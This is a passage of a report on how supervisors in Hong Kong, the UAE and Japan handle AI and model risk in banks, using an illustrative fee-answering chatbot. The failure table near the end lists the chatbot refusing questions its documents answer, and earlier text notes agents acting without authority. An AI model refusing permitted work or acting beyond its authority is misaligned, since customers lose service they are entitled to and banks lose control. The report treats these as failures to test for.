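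On 15 October the HKMA published a framework named "ART" (accountability, resilience and trust) to support banks in using AI responsibly, according to 第一财经's *香港金管局公布“ART”框架 推动银行业负责任应用人工智能* (2026). The three headings correspond to themes of the 2019 letter: boards answer for what AI does, banks can suspend it and fall back on something else, and customers know when they are dealing with it. A bank that has already acted on the letter should therefore have some evidence to show under each heading. In 2024, when the 2019 principles were almost five years old, the HKMA had said it would update them from time to time.

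Supervisors then turned to AI agents. In early November the HKMA launched Project SAGE to explore safeguards for autonomous financial transactions (Cheng, 2026, *Know your agent*). *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* (Lai, 2026) reports that banks have welcomed the HKMA's latest paper, but that smaller ones may struggle with model governance. This is plausible, because a small bank can buy the same agent as a large one but can't as easily hire people able to challenge it.

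The SFC published its first survey of AI at large firms on 2 November. All of the firms surveyed used AI, and nine in ten expected to speed up their adoption (李, 2026, *證監會警告AI發展超越監管能力*). Because the survey covered only large firms, it doesn't show how much the city's many small brokers use AI.

The same day, the SFC's chief executive, Julia Leung, promised further guidance on agents, which will draw on the survey and the sandbox trials. In her speech, covered in 金融界's *梁凤仪：香港金融中介机构应用AI规模及速度日渐提升 将按情况就代理型AI的采用提供额外指引* (2026), she acknowledged that having people review every intermediate step is impractical, and called instead for human accountability and oversight across the whole workflow. Agents can act without authority, disrupt other institutions by accident and compound mistakes from one step to the next. For example, an agent that gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time completes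 the whole chain correctly only about 90% of the time.

Leung suggested that firms first give agents more freedom in low-impact, reversible work, such as back-office processing. Investment advice, portfolio decisions and trading need stricter safeguards. By that test, a broker might let its fee assistant refund a small charge on its own, because the broker can correct a mistaken refund. It should not let the assistant move a client into a cheaper fund, because the client may lose money before anyone notices the mistake.

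This is compatible with the 2024 circular, since a person can still check the final recommendation. But the check becomes less informative as agents do more. An employee who sees only the recommendation can confirm the fund's fee and still miss that the agent misread the client's income three steps earlier. The sandbox may not help for a while, because a firm selected on the day applications closed would normally finish between the end of December 2026 and the end of February 2027.

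### How often the HKMA inspects model risk

The HKMA reports its supervisory activity each year, and the figures in the table come from the *Banking Stability* chapter of its 2025 annual report.

| Activity | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All on-site examinations | 119 | 138 |
| On-site: model risk management | 0 | 1 |
| On-site: operational and technology risk | 27 | 28 |
| All thematic reviews (reviews of a single subject) | 654 | 1,069 |
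| Thematic: model risk management | 7 | 9 |
| Thematic: operational and technology risk | 64 | 98 |

The HKMA made one on-site examination of model risk management in 2024 and 2025. Including thematic reviews, it carried out seven model risk exercises in 2024 and ten in 2025. The HKMA did much more supervision overall in 2025, but model risk's share of on-site examinations and thematic reviews did not grow. It was 0.9% in 2024 and about 0.8% in 2025. The HKMA supervised 176 institutions at the end of 2025, so at ten a year, with no repeats, it would need almost 18 years to reach them all.

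That average exaggerates the gap, because many of the 176 are unlikely to have enough models to justify a visit. The HKMA lists only five banks as systemically important, and a supervisor would do better to visit those repeatedly than to visit every bank once. Even so, a bank running the fee assistant shouldn't expect an inspector to find the flaws in its validation, because only the bank's own validators and auditors check it every year.

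The HKMA looked at more than one bank's models in 2025, because examiners can also come across models in other work. They carried out eight examinations of how banks apply the international capital rules, which let some banks use their own credit models, and they reviewed banks' adoption of AI for spotting suspicious transactions. A fault in a chatbot could turn up in a technology examination or a consumer protection review. The HKMA also used the Banking Ordinance that year to order outside reports on controls at three banks. Such reports suit subjects in which its own staff are short of specialists.

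The figures also do not show whether the single model risk examination covered a credit scorecard, a trading model, an AI system or something else. They count visits without recording their length or findings, and they predate the ART framework and Project SAGE. The HKMA's table has no line for AI, so unless the HKMA adds one, a sharp rise in AI inspections during 2026 could be hidden in the totals for technology risk.

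## Which rules apply in Dubai's financial centre, and how do they differ from the rest of the UAE?

Hong Kong divides supervision by type of firm, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) also divides it by location. The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) is a business district with its own commercial laws, courts and financial supervisor, so a bank there works under different AI rules from a bank just outside it. The district's supervisor has sent firms a letter about AI, while banks outside the district must follow the central bank's detailed model standards.

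### Who supervises which bank

The DIFC is a *financial free zone*, an area exempt from the UAE's federal civil and commercial laws. The Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA) licenses and supervises the financial firms there. A separate official, the Commissioner of Data Protection, enforces the centre's data protection law. Federal criminal law still applies. In June 2026 the DFSA reminded firms to follow federal anti-money-laundering rules, according to Waystone's *Regulatory Update June 2026* (2026), a compliance consultancy's monthly digest. Abu Dhabi has a similar free zone with its own supervisor.

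In the rest of the country, which lawyers call "onshore", the Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE) supervises banks, insurers, exchange houses and payment firms, and a federal data protection law applies.

Some banking groups fall under both systems. *Federal Decree by Law of 2025 Regarding the Central Bank* (UAE Legislation, 2025) counts an onshore branch or subsidiary of a free-zone firm as a licensed institution. A DIFC bank that opens such a branch would have to follow the central bank's rules there, even if the branch and the head office use the same AI system.

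Waystone reports that at the end of 2025 the DFSA regulated 1,050 entities, and that the banks among them had combined balance sheets of $251 billion. They mostly serve companies and wealthy clients, so the fee assistant would have different users in the DIFC than onshore. It might serve a private bank's clients in the DIFC and a retail bank's card customers onshore, and either group could ask about a charge in Tokyo.

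### What firms told the DFSA in 2025

The DFSA describes its approach as technology-neutral, meaning that it regulates how firms manage risk rather than which tools they use. As AI spread, it surveyed firms about what they were doing with it in July 2024 and June 2025. The counts below come from the DFSA (2025) report on the second survey, and the shares of firms using generative AI are calculated from them.

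| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 544 (83% of those asked) | 661 (88%) |
| Firms using AI | 177 (33%) | 345 (52%) |
| Firms using generative AI | 119 (22%) | 317 (48%) |
| Firms with AI across a considerable share of a business area | 41 | 121 |
| Firms with AI that is critical to a business area | 17 | 29 |

The DFSA (2025) press release led with a 166% rise in the number of firms using generative AI, from 119 to 317. But 117 more firms answered the second survey. The share of respondents using generative AI rose by about 119%, more than doubling in a year.

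The high response rate makes the 52% figure fairly reliable. The true share would be 46% if none of the roughly 90 firms that did not answer used AI, and 58% if all of them did. Self-reporting is a weakness, because a firm whose staff paste documents into a chatbot without telling anyone would have counted itself as a non-user.

Most of the AI in use was for internal work such as legal, finance and compliance tasks. The DFSA puts customer-facing uses like the fee assistant at 21%, and counts 109 firms that had deployed them. A chart in the same report counts 146 firms in a broader category of uses that affect outsiders or could do so. Between 32% and 42% of the firms using AI therefore had something that might reach a client, so firms seem less cautious than the 21% figure suggests.

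The governance results are harder to interpret because the report is inconsistent. Its summary says 60% of firms had some form of AI governance, while the body gives 70% of the firms that use AI. The DFSA also reports that almost 90% of firms had made someone responsible for AI, but that 72 firms (21% of AI users) had no clear accountability. These last two percentages can't both be right for the same group of firms, and the 21% is safer because it matches the count.

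The most worrying result is the share of firms with critical AI that had no governance framework, which is 26% in the text but 38% in the chart. Only 29 firms had critical AI, so between seven and eleven lacked a framework. That is too few to say much about a trend, but a supervisor could contact each one.

Most firms in the DFSA's survey relied on outside developers, and 60% ran more than 90% of their AI applications on cloud platforms, nearly always those of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The DFSA didn't publish how many firms validate their AI, so it is unclear from the survey whether the firms with governance frameworks also test their AI.

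When the DFSA asked what would help, 526 of the 661 firms wanted it to clarify how existing rules apply to AI, and 459 wanted practical papers on AI uses and governance. In 2024, firms most often named lack of expertise as their main difficulty in governing AI, but by 2025 they most often named lack of regulatory guidance. That complaint was fair, because the DFSA had not yet written to firms about what it expected.

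### The letter of 4 June 2026

Seven months after publishing the survey, the DFSA wrote to the senior executive officers of its firms, the people who run them day to day. The DFSA (2026) lists the letter under the title *DFSA regulatory expectations on artificial intelligence risk management in the DIFC*. Waystone summarises the expectations in this order:

1. Firms remain fully accountable for their use of AI, including AI from third parties.
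2. Senior managers oversee AI and make sure that the firm uses it in a controlled way.
3. Firms have clear roles, policies and procedures for AI, and bring it into their existing risk management.
4. Firms identify, assess and manage the risks in proportion, including model risk, misconduct towards clients and financial crime.
5. Firms can explain their AI, particularly where it may affect clients or markets.
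6. Firms keep their data accurate and consider whether outcomes are biased or unfair.
7. Firms effectively oversee outsourced AI and other third-party providers.
8. Firms test, validate and monitor AI so that it stays reliable and fit for purpose.

The DFSA therefore asks for validation and vendor oversight, but Waystone's summary doesn't say who should validate, how often, or whether validators must be independent of the people who built the system. It doesn't mention an inventory either. Under these eight points, a private bank could have the fee assistant's own project team test it and call that validation, although an examiner might well disagree. The bank would still be wise to keep a list of its AI systems, because its senior managers would struggle to oversee systems they have no record of.

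The expectations in the DFSA's letter are guidelines, so a firm does not break a rule just by falling short of them. But the DFSA's binding rules require firms to have adequate systems and controls, and a firm that let an untested assistant mislead clients could breach those rules. The DFSA also has a binding rule on cyber risk, which has required every firm to run a cyber risk programme since January 2024. It could write a similar rule for AI, and it told firms that it would consider whether further action is needed.

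The letter partly answers the 526 firms, which wanted to know how existing rules apply to AI. The DFSA expects AI to go through the same risk management as everything else. For detail, it refers firms to 2021 UAE guidelines on "enabling technologies", which cover AI alongside tools such as cloud computing and biometrics. The DFSA, the central bank and two other UAE supervisors issued those guidelines together, so the DIFC and the onshore UAE share them. The guidelines predate the spread of chatbots built on large language models, and they offer validators little help with problems such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy.

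### Regulation 10

The firmest AI rule in the DIFC comes from data protection law. Regulation 10, added to the centre's data protection regulations in September 2023, covers personal data processed by "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems". The fee assistant is such a system, since it reads a client's card transactions before it replies. An assistant that only recited the price list would come closer to falling outside the regulation, although clients tend to volunteer personal details.

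Regulation 10 has four main parts that matter to a bank.

When someone first uses the service, the bank must clearly tell them that it uses such a system, what the system does with their data and how this may affect their rights. A line in the general terms and conditions would not be enough.

The bank must be able to show that the system follows the regulation's principles, such as fairness and transparency. This includes showing what makes the system bring in a person when its output might treat someone unfairly. For the assistant, the bank must show the instructions and software that pass a disputed charge to an employee, along with records that the handover works.

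A firm may use a system for high-risk processing only if the commissioner has set audit and certification requirements, the system meets them, and people have defined or approved the purposes for which it uses the data.

*An officer.* For high-risk processing the firm must also appoint an Autonomous Systems Officer, whose role is similar to a data protection officer's.

Whether the fee assistant is high-risk is arguable. The factors under DIFC law include new technology that materially increases the risk to people, large volumes of data, and automated evaluations that seriously affect someone. An assistant that looks up one client's card payment to explain a charge does not seem high-risk. If the bank let it use the same transaction history to judge whether the client could afford a loan, it would be hard to argue that the processing was not high-risk.

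To meet the certification condition, a firm with a high-risk system depends on the commissioner having a working certification scheme, and the DIFC was still revising this part of the regulation in 2026. On 18 June it proposed strengthening Regulation 10's requirements on building safety into systems and clarifying the certification duties and the officer's role. It also proposed a new Regulation 11, which would let the commissioner recognise accreditation and certification schemes. Waystone gives 18 July as the deadline for comments. It is unclear how actively the commissioner enforces the high-risk conditions in the meantime, so a bank planning a high-risk use would do well to ask the commissioner's office before building it.

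Regulation 10 does little to ensure that the assistant's answers are correct. If the assistant tells a client the wrong fee for a payment in Tokyo, the bank may still have met every duty on notice, evidence and data. The law requires a DIFC bank to tell clients that they are talking to AI, but validating the AI's answers is only a supervisory expectation, set out in the DFSA's letter.

### The central bank's model standards

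The strict text onshore is the CBUAE's *Model Management Standards* (2022), which apply to all banks that the central bank licenses, including small banks, Islamic banks and branches of foreign banks. The standards draw heavily on the 2011 US guidance. They define a model in almost the same words and include both "effective challenge" and the three lines of defence.

The central bank was much blunter than the Federal Reserve and OCC, though. It uses "must" for what is mandatory and "should" for what it strongly recommends. A bank that repeatedly falls short can face formal enforcement action, and a bank that doesn't fix a model's defects may have to hold extra capital. By contrast, US agencies have told banks since April 2026 that they won't criticise them for not following the model guidance.

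Many of the requirements are unusually specific:

- The bank keeps an inventory of every model it uses for decisions, including third-party models and those it has retired. A recalibrated model gets a new identification number.
- It sorts models into at least two tiers by risk. Validators check a top-tier retail scorecard at least once a year and a lower-tier one every three years.
- A Model Oversight Committee, separate from the existing risk committees, meets at least quarterly. Most of its members come from outside the business lines.
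- Validators don't report to the business lines, and internal auditors may not validate models. The HKMA, as a comparison, lists internal audit among the parties that could do so.
- A review of a model's design and documents is not a complete validation. Validators must also test its numerical output, and if there is too little data for that, the bank has to record the validation as incomplete.

In the UAE, even a bank whose most complex models are a few scorecards needs a separate committee. ASIFMA opposed a milder committee requirement in Singapore that was limited to firms with material AI exposure.

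The central bank's standards are ambiguous about whether they cover the fee assistant. Under the standards, a model produces "quantitative estimates", whereas the assistant produces prose. But their table of common model types covered "at a minimum" includes "Artificial Intelligence". It appears next to budgeting and marketing models, which suggests that the drafters had predictive AI in mind. The standards date from November 2022, the month in which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

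If the CBUAE's rules do apply in full, the assistant would have serious difficulty complying. The CBUAE states that a third-party method the bank does not fully understand "must not be considered fit for purpose", and neither the bank nor the vendor fully understands the vendor's large language model. Banks must also be able to refer or roll back to previous models, which they can't guarantee when the vendor may switch off an old version.

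Another provision allows a bank that could gather its own data to rely only temporarily on a model that a vendor has calibrated on outside data. That is sensible for default rates, since a UAE bank should not price local loans with a model fitted to borrowers in another country. Applied to language models, the provision would require banks to train their own, which few could afford and which would probably work worse.

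These provisions would make it almost impossible to use vendor-hosted generative AI. The central bank probably does not want that, because in 2026 it issued a note that assumes banks will use such tools.

### The February 2026 note on AI

The central bank's guidance note on AI and machine learning is dated 11 February 2026, and the bank announced it on 23 February (CBUAE, 2026). The note applies to every institution the central bank licenses, whereas the model standards apply only to banks. It explicitly covers large language models (Hadef & Partners, 2026) and supplements the model standards.

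The central bank's guidance note isn't legally binding, and it uses "should" throughout except in its definitions, according to Axxion's *The CBUAE AI Guidance Note* (2026). Axxion nonetheless warns insurers that the central bank could treat serious non-compliance as a governance failure, with fines of up to AED 100 million (about $27 million) under the insurance law. Axxion sells AI-based motor claims handling designed to be auditable, so it benefits if insurers are nervous. Hadef & Partners predicts only that the note will feature in supervisors' conversations and assessments, which seems the better guide, at least until the central bank issues a fine.

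The expectations are stricter when AI makes a "high-impact decision", meaning one that materially affects a customer's access to financial products or services, such as a loan approval or an insurance claim. Customers should then get an explanation and be able to ask for a person to review the decision. Hadef & Partners thinks that fully automated credit decisions with no possibility of human intervention are unlikely to satisfy the central bank.

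Pinsent Masons' *UAE Central Bank publishes responsible AI guidance for financial sector* (2026) sets out three forms of human oversight. With a person *in the loop*, the AI recommends and the person decides. With a person *on the loop*, the AI handles routine tasks while the person monitors it and can step in. The central bank accepts AI with a person *out of the loop* only for low-risk, non-material processes.

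The fee assistant fits the middle category. It could answer customers directly from its first day while staff checked samples of its replies. The HKMA's early stage of human control would not allow this. An onshore bank could adopt that early stage voluntarily, and probably should for a few weeks.

Several other expectations go beyond what the DFSA asked for, at least in Waystone's account of the letter. Institutions should keep an inventory of their AI systems that lists each one's name, purpose and risk rating. They should test for discriminatory outcomes once a year and whenever they upgrade or materially change a model, and test a vendor's automatic updates before these go live. They should also periodically have independent outsiders challenge their use of AI, and always keep the "clear and immediate ability, with human intervention," to stop using a system.

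The central bank wants contracts with AI suppliers to give institutions audit and information rights, along with annual independent cybersecurity reviews. Axxion adds that third-party models should meet the same standards as models built in-house, though this is hard to do.

Mustafa Domanic, a consultant quoted in Reddy (2026), expects the central bank's note to speed up adoption because banks now have a clearer idea of what responsible use looks like. The survey of DIFC firms lends this some support, since many named regulatory uncertainty as a barrier to using AI. However, according to Axxion, the central bank, unlike MAS, gave institutions no transition period, so a UAE bank whose assistant was already running when the note appeared in February 2026 had no extra time to bring it into line.

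### The fee assistant on both sides of the line

| Question | Private bank in the DIFC | Retail bank onshore |
|---|---|---|
| Does the supervisor expect validation? | Yes, with testing and monitoring | Yes, and the model standards make independent validation mandatory if the assistant counts as a model |
| Should it be in an inventory? | Waystone's summary mentions none | Yes, with name, purpose and risk rating |
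| What about the vendor? | Effective oversight; the bank stays accountable | The same, plus audit rights, yearly cybersecurity reviews and tests of automatic updates |
| What do customers learn? | A clear notice at first use, required by law | That they are talking to AI, in plain Arabic and English |
| Which AI-related texts bind the bank? | Regulation 10 | The model standards, so far as they apply |

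An inspector could check the language expectation more easily than the others, by opening the app. The expectation also changes what the bank has to test, because the assistant may read an Arabic question correctly, retrieve the fee from an English price list and then translate the conditions badly. A validator who tested only in English would miss this error.

Testing in both Arabic and English doesn't take much staff time. Suppose the vendor upgrades its model four times a year, and each time the bank puts the same 500 questions to the assistant in both languages. Reviewers then read 4,000 replies a year. At two minutes each, that takes 133 hours, or between three and four weeks of one person's time. It is harder to get the vendor to give notice of an upgrade and keep the old version running until the tests are done, and that depends on the contract.

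The onshore bank also has to decide whether to enter the assistant in its model inventory under the 2022 standards or keep a separate AI list under the 2026 note. If it calls the assistant a model, it invites questions about how it can fully understand a vendor's product. If it doesn't, it may have to explain why its inventory omits a type of model that the central bank listed by name. The bank could reasonably put the assistant in the inventory, record its score on a fixed set of questions as the numerical part of validation, and write down which requirements it can't meet and why. Under the standards, when validation is incomplete, the committee decides whether to use the model in light of the remaining risk.

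A private bank in the DIFC has more freedom but less guidance than an onshore bank. If it also plans an onshore branch, it should build its AI assistant to the central bank's expectations from the start, because adding an inventory entry, a shut-off and an Arabic test set later would cost more. Regulation 10 would still govern the DIFC side, so the group would need two customer notices for one assistant. More than half of the firms in the DFSA's survey wanted the UAE's supervisors to harmonise their AI rules.

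## Have other Asian and Gulf supervisors extended model rules or written separate ones for AI?

Japan has extended its model rules to generative AI. The Financial Services Agency (FSA) counts it among the models that the largest banks should manage under principles issued in 2021. The FSA's separate paper on AI, updated in March 2026, sets no expectations. The fee assistant would therefore come under the 2021 principles at one of Japan's biggest banks, and under general law at a small regional one.

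India's central bank proposed model risk rules in 2024 and published a committee's report on AI in 2025. Malaysia's central bank published a discussion paper on AI in 2025, and Qatar's issued an AI guideline in 2024. Japan's choices don't show whether those texts are binding, how they treat validation, or what supervisors in South Korea and Saudi Arabia expect.

### The 2021 principles

Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) consulted on its model risk principles in the summer of 2021 and reported receiving 87 comments from 61 people and organisations. The final text, *Principles for Model Risk Management* (2021), covers banks that the FSA considers important to the whole financial system. It also covers the Japanese subsidiaries of the largest foreign banks if those subsidiaries use models that the FSA has approved for regulatory purposes.

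The definition of a model is wider than the 2011 American one. A model still has to be a quantitative process that applies theories and assumptions to data, but its output may be a score or a classification, and may be wholly qualitative. The fee assistant calculates which fragment of text should come next and produces prose, so it fits the definition fairly easily. But each firm identifies its own models, so a bank could argue that a particular chatbot isn't one.

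Under these principles, risk staff in a bank's second line of defence should validate a model before it goes into official use, then approve it, approve it with conditions, or reject it. A bank may use an unapproved model only as a temporary exception, under rigorous control by the same staff. The principles do not require banks to ask the FSA for permission to launch a chatbot or to notify the regulator afterwards.

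The FSA lets the team that built or owns a model validate it in some cases, provided the second line reviews the work. That is a little stricter than the peer review MAS found in Singapore's banks, where another development team could be the only check on a lower-risk system.

For vendor models, the FSA gives much the same advice as the 2011 US guidance. Banks should get what information the vendor will share, validate the model on that basis and have a contingency plan. The FSA wants them to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and leaves each bank to decide what is acceptable.

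The FSA's principles are guidelines. It calls them expectations, uses "should" throughout, and looks more at whether a bank's framework works as a whole than at compliance with each item. A bank that skipped one validation would probably have to discuss it with its supervisor, but a second line of defence that never refused anything might concern the supervisor more.

### What the large banks did about AI

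Three years later, the FSA reported on the firms' progress in its *金融機関のモデル・リスク管理の高度化に向けたプログレスレポート(2024)* (2024). Before 2021, all of them had some control over important models, such as those for capital and market risk. Many did not independently validate their other models, and left newer ones, including AI, out of their model risk routines altogether. By 2024, all had largely built a framework and started to use it.

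The report defines "AI models" to include generative AI and states that firms should manage the risks of AI models as they manage those of other models. This brings the fee assistant under the 2021 principles. The FSA also wants firms to consider AI-specific risks when they rate a model, but it doesn't explain how to validate an AI model. All the firms were still looking for a method. The FSA describes five of the firms without naming them.

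| Firm | Is AI in its model risk framework? | How it checks AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, several AI models in the inventory | Looks at the accuracy of outputs for now; second-line validation still to come |
| B | Preparing to include it | The development team checks accuracy, with no clear framework |
| C | Yes, several AI models in the inventory | Studies how outputs respond to inputs, as in a stress test, and is building up expertise |
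| D | No, because its AI is only on trial | Studying methods |
| E | No | Relies on a separate internal rulebook for AI, and has yet to work out how it relates to the model rules |

Five firms is a small sample, and most of their AI was predictive, used for tasks such as detecting fraud or identifying borrowers in trouble. They still used generative AI only for tasks like office work. But these were among the best-resourced firms in the country, and none described an established way for independent staff to validate AI. If they found fraud models hard to validate, they would have found the fee assistant harder.

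The FSA contrasts this with what the second line can do when it understands a model. At one firm, validators found that the builders of a property-price model had not properly tested how its input variables related to one another, and told them to reconsider the model and back-test it. Validators need to see a model's variables to make that objection, and they cannot see them in a vendor's language model.

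Some firms allow a shortcut when a vendor won't supply enough information about its model. Staff can review the vendor's own test results instead of validating the model independently, on conditions such as checking the outputs and confirming that the bank's use matches what the vendor intended. The second condition is a meaningful check for a fraud detector, but a general-purpose model is intended for nearly everything, so the fee assistant would pass without anyone learning much. The vendor's results also wouldn't show whether the assistant reads this bank's price list correctly.

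A few subsidiaries of foreign banks do better by having vendors fill in the bank's own model documentation template. This lets the bank choose the questions, although it presumably works best for a large customer that a vendor doesn't want to lose.

Both the business lines and the risk function are short of staff. Firms typically validate their highest-rated models at least every two or three years, and low-rated ones every four or five years or only when something prompts it. Many have hundreds of models, and some have more than 1,000. A bank that validated 200 models every two years and another 800 every five would do 260 validations a year. If it added 60 uses of one vendor's language model and revalidated each use whenever the vendor updated the model, four updates a year would add 240 validations.

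The principles don't require this, because the second line only has to consider whether a material change needs validation. But a bank short of validators has an incentive to decide that a vendor's update isn't material.

### A paper that asks for nothing

The FSA published its discussion paper on AI in March 2025 and revised it a year later, after a forum with firms that ran from June to December 2025. It announced the new version in *Publication of AI Discussion Paper (Version 1.1)* (2026). The revised paper, *AI ディスカッションペーパー（第 1.1 版）* (2026), covers the whole financial sector. The FSA calls the analysis preliminary and says the paper neither shows what supervisors will look for nor asks firms to take particular steps.

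The FSA repeats the 2024 position that firms should manage AI models like any others, in proportion to their risk. It suggests that firms might keep a list of the important ones, as the 2021 principles do. It also promises to encourage firms to follow existing laws, principles and guidelines whether or not they use AI. The paper adds no new duties, but existing duties still apply to the firms that already had them.

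Firms told the FSA that generative AI doesn't fit the older methods, for much the same reasons that the fee assistant doesn't, and that no established measures exist for judging its performance. One firm pointed out that a bank without good measures also can't compare vendors systematically. Another worried that after a serious incident nobody would be able to establish the cause or who was responsible.

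Some firms hoped that the authorities or an industry body would write guidelines, and expected to manage by trial and error until then. In an FSA survey in late 2024, model risk management came third among the subjects that firms said needed clearer rules, after personal data and IT governance. The survey was voluntary and 130 firms answered, so its results reflect firms already interested in AI more than the sector as a whole.

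Japan's FSA proposes more dialogue. It gives unusual space to the risk of not using AI, fearing that firms that hold back will become unable to provide good services. It notes that the share of people who think existing rules let them use AI safely is much lower in Japan than in other countries. It promises not to respond to problems in a way that discourages firms from using AI, and wants to offer "safe harbours" by clarifying how existing rules apply.

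This is a reasonable worry, but it doesn't by itself resolve the firms' request for a method of judging whether a check is good enough. A safe harbour is useful to a bank only if the bank can tell whether it qualifies.

Validators need to decide how many mistakes are too many. The FSA thinks it is probably inappropriate to demand an AI that never errs, since people make mistakes too. This suggests comparing the fee assistant with call-centre staff. If staff misquote a fee in 3% of calls and the assistant does so in 2%, the assistant looks better.

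The comparison can mislead, though, because employees make different mistakes from one another, while an assistant that retrieves an old price list gives the same wrong figure to every customer who asks. One firm told the FSA that old information in the documents makes invented answers more likely, because the outdated version can appear more often than the current one.

### Safeguards for customer-facing AI

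In the 2024 survey, hardly any firms let generative AI answer customers directly, but some had begun to by the time of the forum. One had launched an avatar in August 2025 that uses generative AI and handles enquiries and routine requests such as a change of address. Others were designing services and described how they planned to limit the risks.

The FSA sorted these into four groups, which the FSA's *Overview of Revisions to AI Discussion Paper (Version 1.1)* (2026) lists in English. Applied to the fee assistant, they would look roughly like this:

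- **Design and testing before launch.** The assistant answers only from retrieved documents, and a filter blocks improper replies, such as a promise that an investment is sure to make money. The bank starts with administrative questions, moves towards financial transactions as it learns, and tests all of this before release.
- **Telling the customer.** A notice explains that the replies come from AI and may be wrong. Each reply shows its source. The customer can switch to a person at any time, and in a longer process can't go on to the next stage until the assistant has confirmed that they understood the last one.
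- **Records and monitoring.** The bank keeps conversation logs, particularly for riskier subjects, looks for bad replies and contacts the customers who received them.
- **Governance.** Senior managers are involved, front-line staff understand the tool, and the controls match the use.

Following up with customers is the most useful of these controls for the person who asked about Tokyo, because it also repairs the damage from a wrong answer, while most of the others only try to prevent one. It depends on the logs, since a bank can't call back the customers who were told last year's fee unless it knows who they were.

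The FSA reports that a common understanding is "steadily emerging" on these measures. That fairly describes what firms at the forum were considering, but many of the measures were still plans, and the FSA gives no results from them. Unlike the HKMA in Hong Kong, the FSA doesn't ask for a person to approve each reply in the early stage. A Japanese bank could let the assistant answer customers directly from the first day without departing from anything the FSA has written about AI.

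One firm at the forum said it involves its system and control departments from the start of each AI project, because the technology moves too fast for them to wait until the end. It recognised that this raises the question of how clearly to separate the business from those who check it. A validator who helped choose the assistant's instructions will find it awkward to reject them later. If the bank has two qualified people, one could advise the project and the other could validate it.

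The FSA plans a more practical project for regional banks, funded from a supplementary budget. The banks will build uses of generative AI, assess them against the law and compliance requirements, and share what they learn. One of the FSA's two examples is a system that searches FAQs and documents to answer customers' enquiries, which is essentially the same as the fee assistant. A small bank with no validators of its own might learn more from a tested example than from another set of principles.

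### The law that binds the fee assistant anyway

The discussion paper describes existing legal duties that bind banks whatever the FSA decides about AI, so this part matters more to them than the paper's status suggests.

If the assistant sends the vendor a customer's card transactions, the vendor is handling personal data on the bank's behalf. Experts at the forum thought the bank must then supervise the vendor as a contractor and check that it won't use the data for further training without the bank's instructions. They also thought that the restrictions on sending data abroad depend on where the vendor is based, not on where its servers are, so a bank that uses a foreign company's model could face those restrictions even if the servers are in Tokyo. The location of the servers still matters for the bank's security duties.

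Investment law applies once the assistant starts to recommend products. Japan's solicitation rules cover approaches to a particular customer that aim to draw them into a transaction, and the FSA expects the same test to apply when AI makes the approach. It judges each case on its substance. The bank would therefore need to test, as a Hong Kong broker would, whether the assistant goes beyond stating a fund's cost and recommends the fund.

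A bank that is unsure about a rule can ask the FinTech Support Desk at Japan's FSA, which took 2,603 enquiries between 2015 and December 2025, some of them about chatbots. The desk aims to reply quickly and doesn't answer in writing, so a bank that wants a written answer has to use a separate government scheme. Both routes are voluntary. In Hong Kong, firms have a legal duty to notify the SFC of high-risk uses, whereas the FSA has to rely on surveys, forums and its regular contact with firms.

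### What seems to drive the choice

Supervisors have taken three approaches. Japan treats generative AI as another kind of model. MAS, Hong Kong's two supervisors and Dubai's DFSA wrote to firms specifically about AI, and US agencies took generative AI out of their model guidance. The UAE's central bank combines the first two. Its model standards list AI, and a later note on AI supplements them.

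Japan's government prefers voluntary effort and wants laws only where that can't be expected to work. The FSA follows this policy, and says that if it finds a serious gap it will first consider revising principles and guidelines, without ruling out legislation. This policy explains the FSA's soft approach, but any explanation of why it put generative AI under its model rules is inference.

The wording and legal force of a supervisor's existing model rules probably shape its approach to AI more than whether it has such rules at all. Japan's FSA needed existing principles to extend, but the United States and the UAE also had model rules, and each did something different with them. Japan's definition of a model has room for qualitative output, and its principles tell banks what to achieve but little about how, so on paper the FSA could extend them to chatbots without difficulty. The UAE's standards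 are binding and, applied in full, would stop most banks from using language models.

Bank size seems to explain why Japan has two texts. The 2021 principles suit firms whose risk departments are big enough to challenge a model's builders, and the FSA limited them to such firms. Generative AI reached small banks quickly because, as the FSA observes, they can use it without training their own model. The discussion paper covers those banks without imposing a validation routine that the largest firms were still struggling to staff.

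Reliance on vendors is a weaker explanation. The FSA thinks it unrealistic for many firms to build their own generative models, and about four in ten survey respondents said choosing a suitable outside provider was difficult. That is a good reason not to require inspection of a model's internals. But firms in Dubai's financial centre also depend mostly on outside developers, and their supervisor wrote to them directly about AI, so vendor reliance can't explain the difference between the two supervisors.

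If the FSA decides that dialogue isn't enough, its easiest option is to extend the 2021 principles to more firms. The principles already allow this, and some regional banks have begun to use them voluntarily. A regional bank's fee assistant would then have an independent validator, at least formally. But the extension would not settle how to validate the assistant, which the largest banks had yet to work out.

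## Can a bank validate a general-purpose model by testing its outputs?

When Japan's FSA reviewed the country's largest banks in 2024, the banks were still looking for a way to validate AI. If nobody at a bank can inspect a model, the obvious way to validate it is to ask it many questions and grade the answers. This works reasonably well for a defined use such as the fee assistant. A few hundred questions can show that the assistant is usually right, but showing that it is almost never wrong takes thousands, and a reliable way to grade the answers.

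### What counts as a failure

A card-default model fails in one way, by predicting the wrong number of defaults, but an AI assistant can fail in several ways, some far more harmful than others. Validators should list the possible failures before they see any replies, because it is easy to excuse a wrong answer that sounds helpful.

*K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Korean university KAIST and the bank KakaoBank, sorts the hallucinations of financial chatbots into five kinds. A reply may contradict the documents, add something they don't support, or answer a different question. It may also refuse a question that the documents answer, or answer one that they don't. A bank could start with these five kinds, but would need to add failures specific to its own service, such as ignoring a report of fraud. The limits in this table are invented.

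| Failure | Example | Limit the bank might set |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fee, or a missing condition | Quotes last year's charge for the Tokyo payment | 1 in 1,000 chats |
| Missed handover | Explains the charge to a customer who says the card was stolen | 1 in 100 fraud reports |
| Advice outside its scope | Suggests a loan to cover the bill | 1 in 1,000 chats |
| Needless refusal | Says it can't find a fee that is in the price list | 1 in 20 chats |

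The last limit is loose because a customer who gets a refusal can still ask a person, while one who is told the wrong fee has no reason to.

### Drawing cases that match real use

The best test questions are a random sample of real customer questions from call transcripts, emails and, once there is a pilot, the assistant's logs. The bank can use this sample to estimate how often the assistant will fail in service. Questions that testers make up can expose faults, but the bank can't use them to estimate the failure rate.

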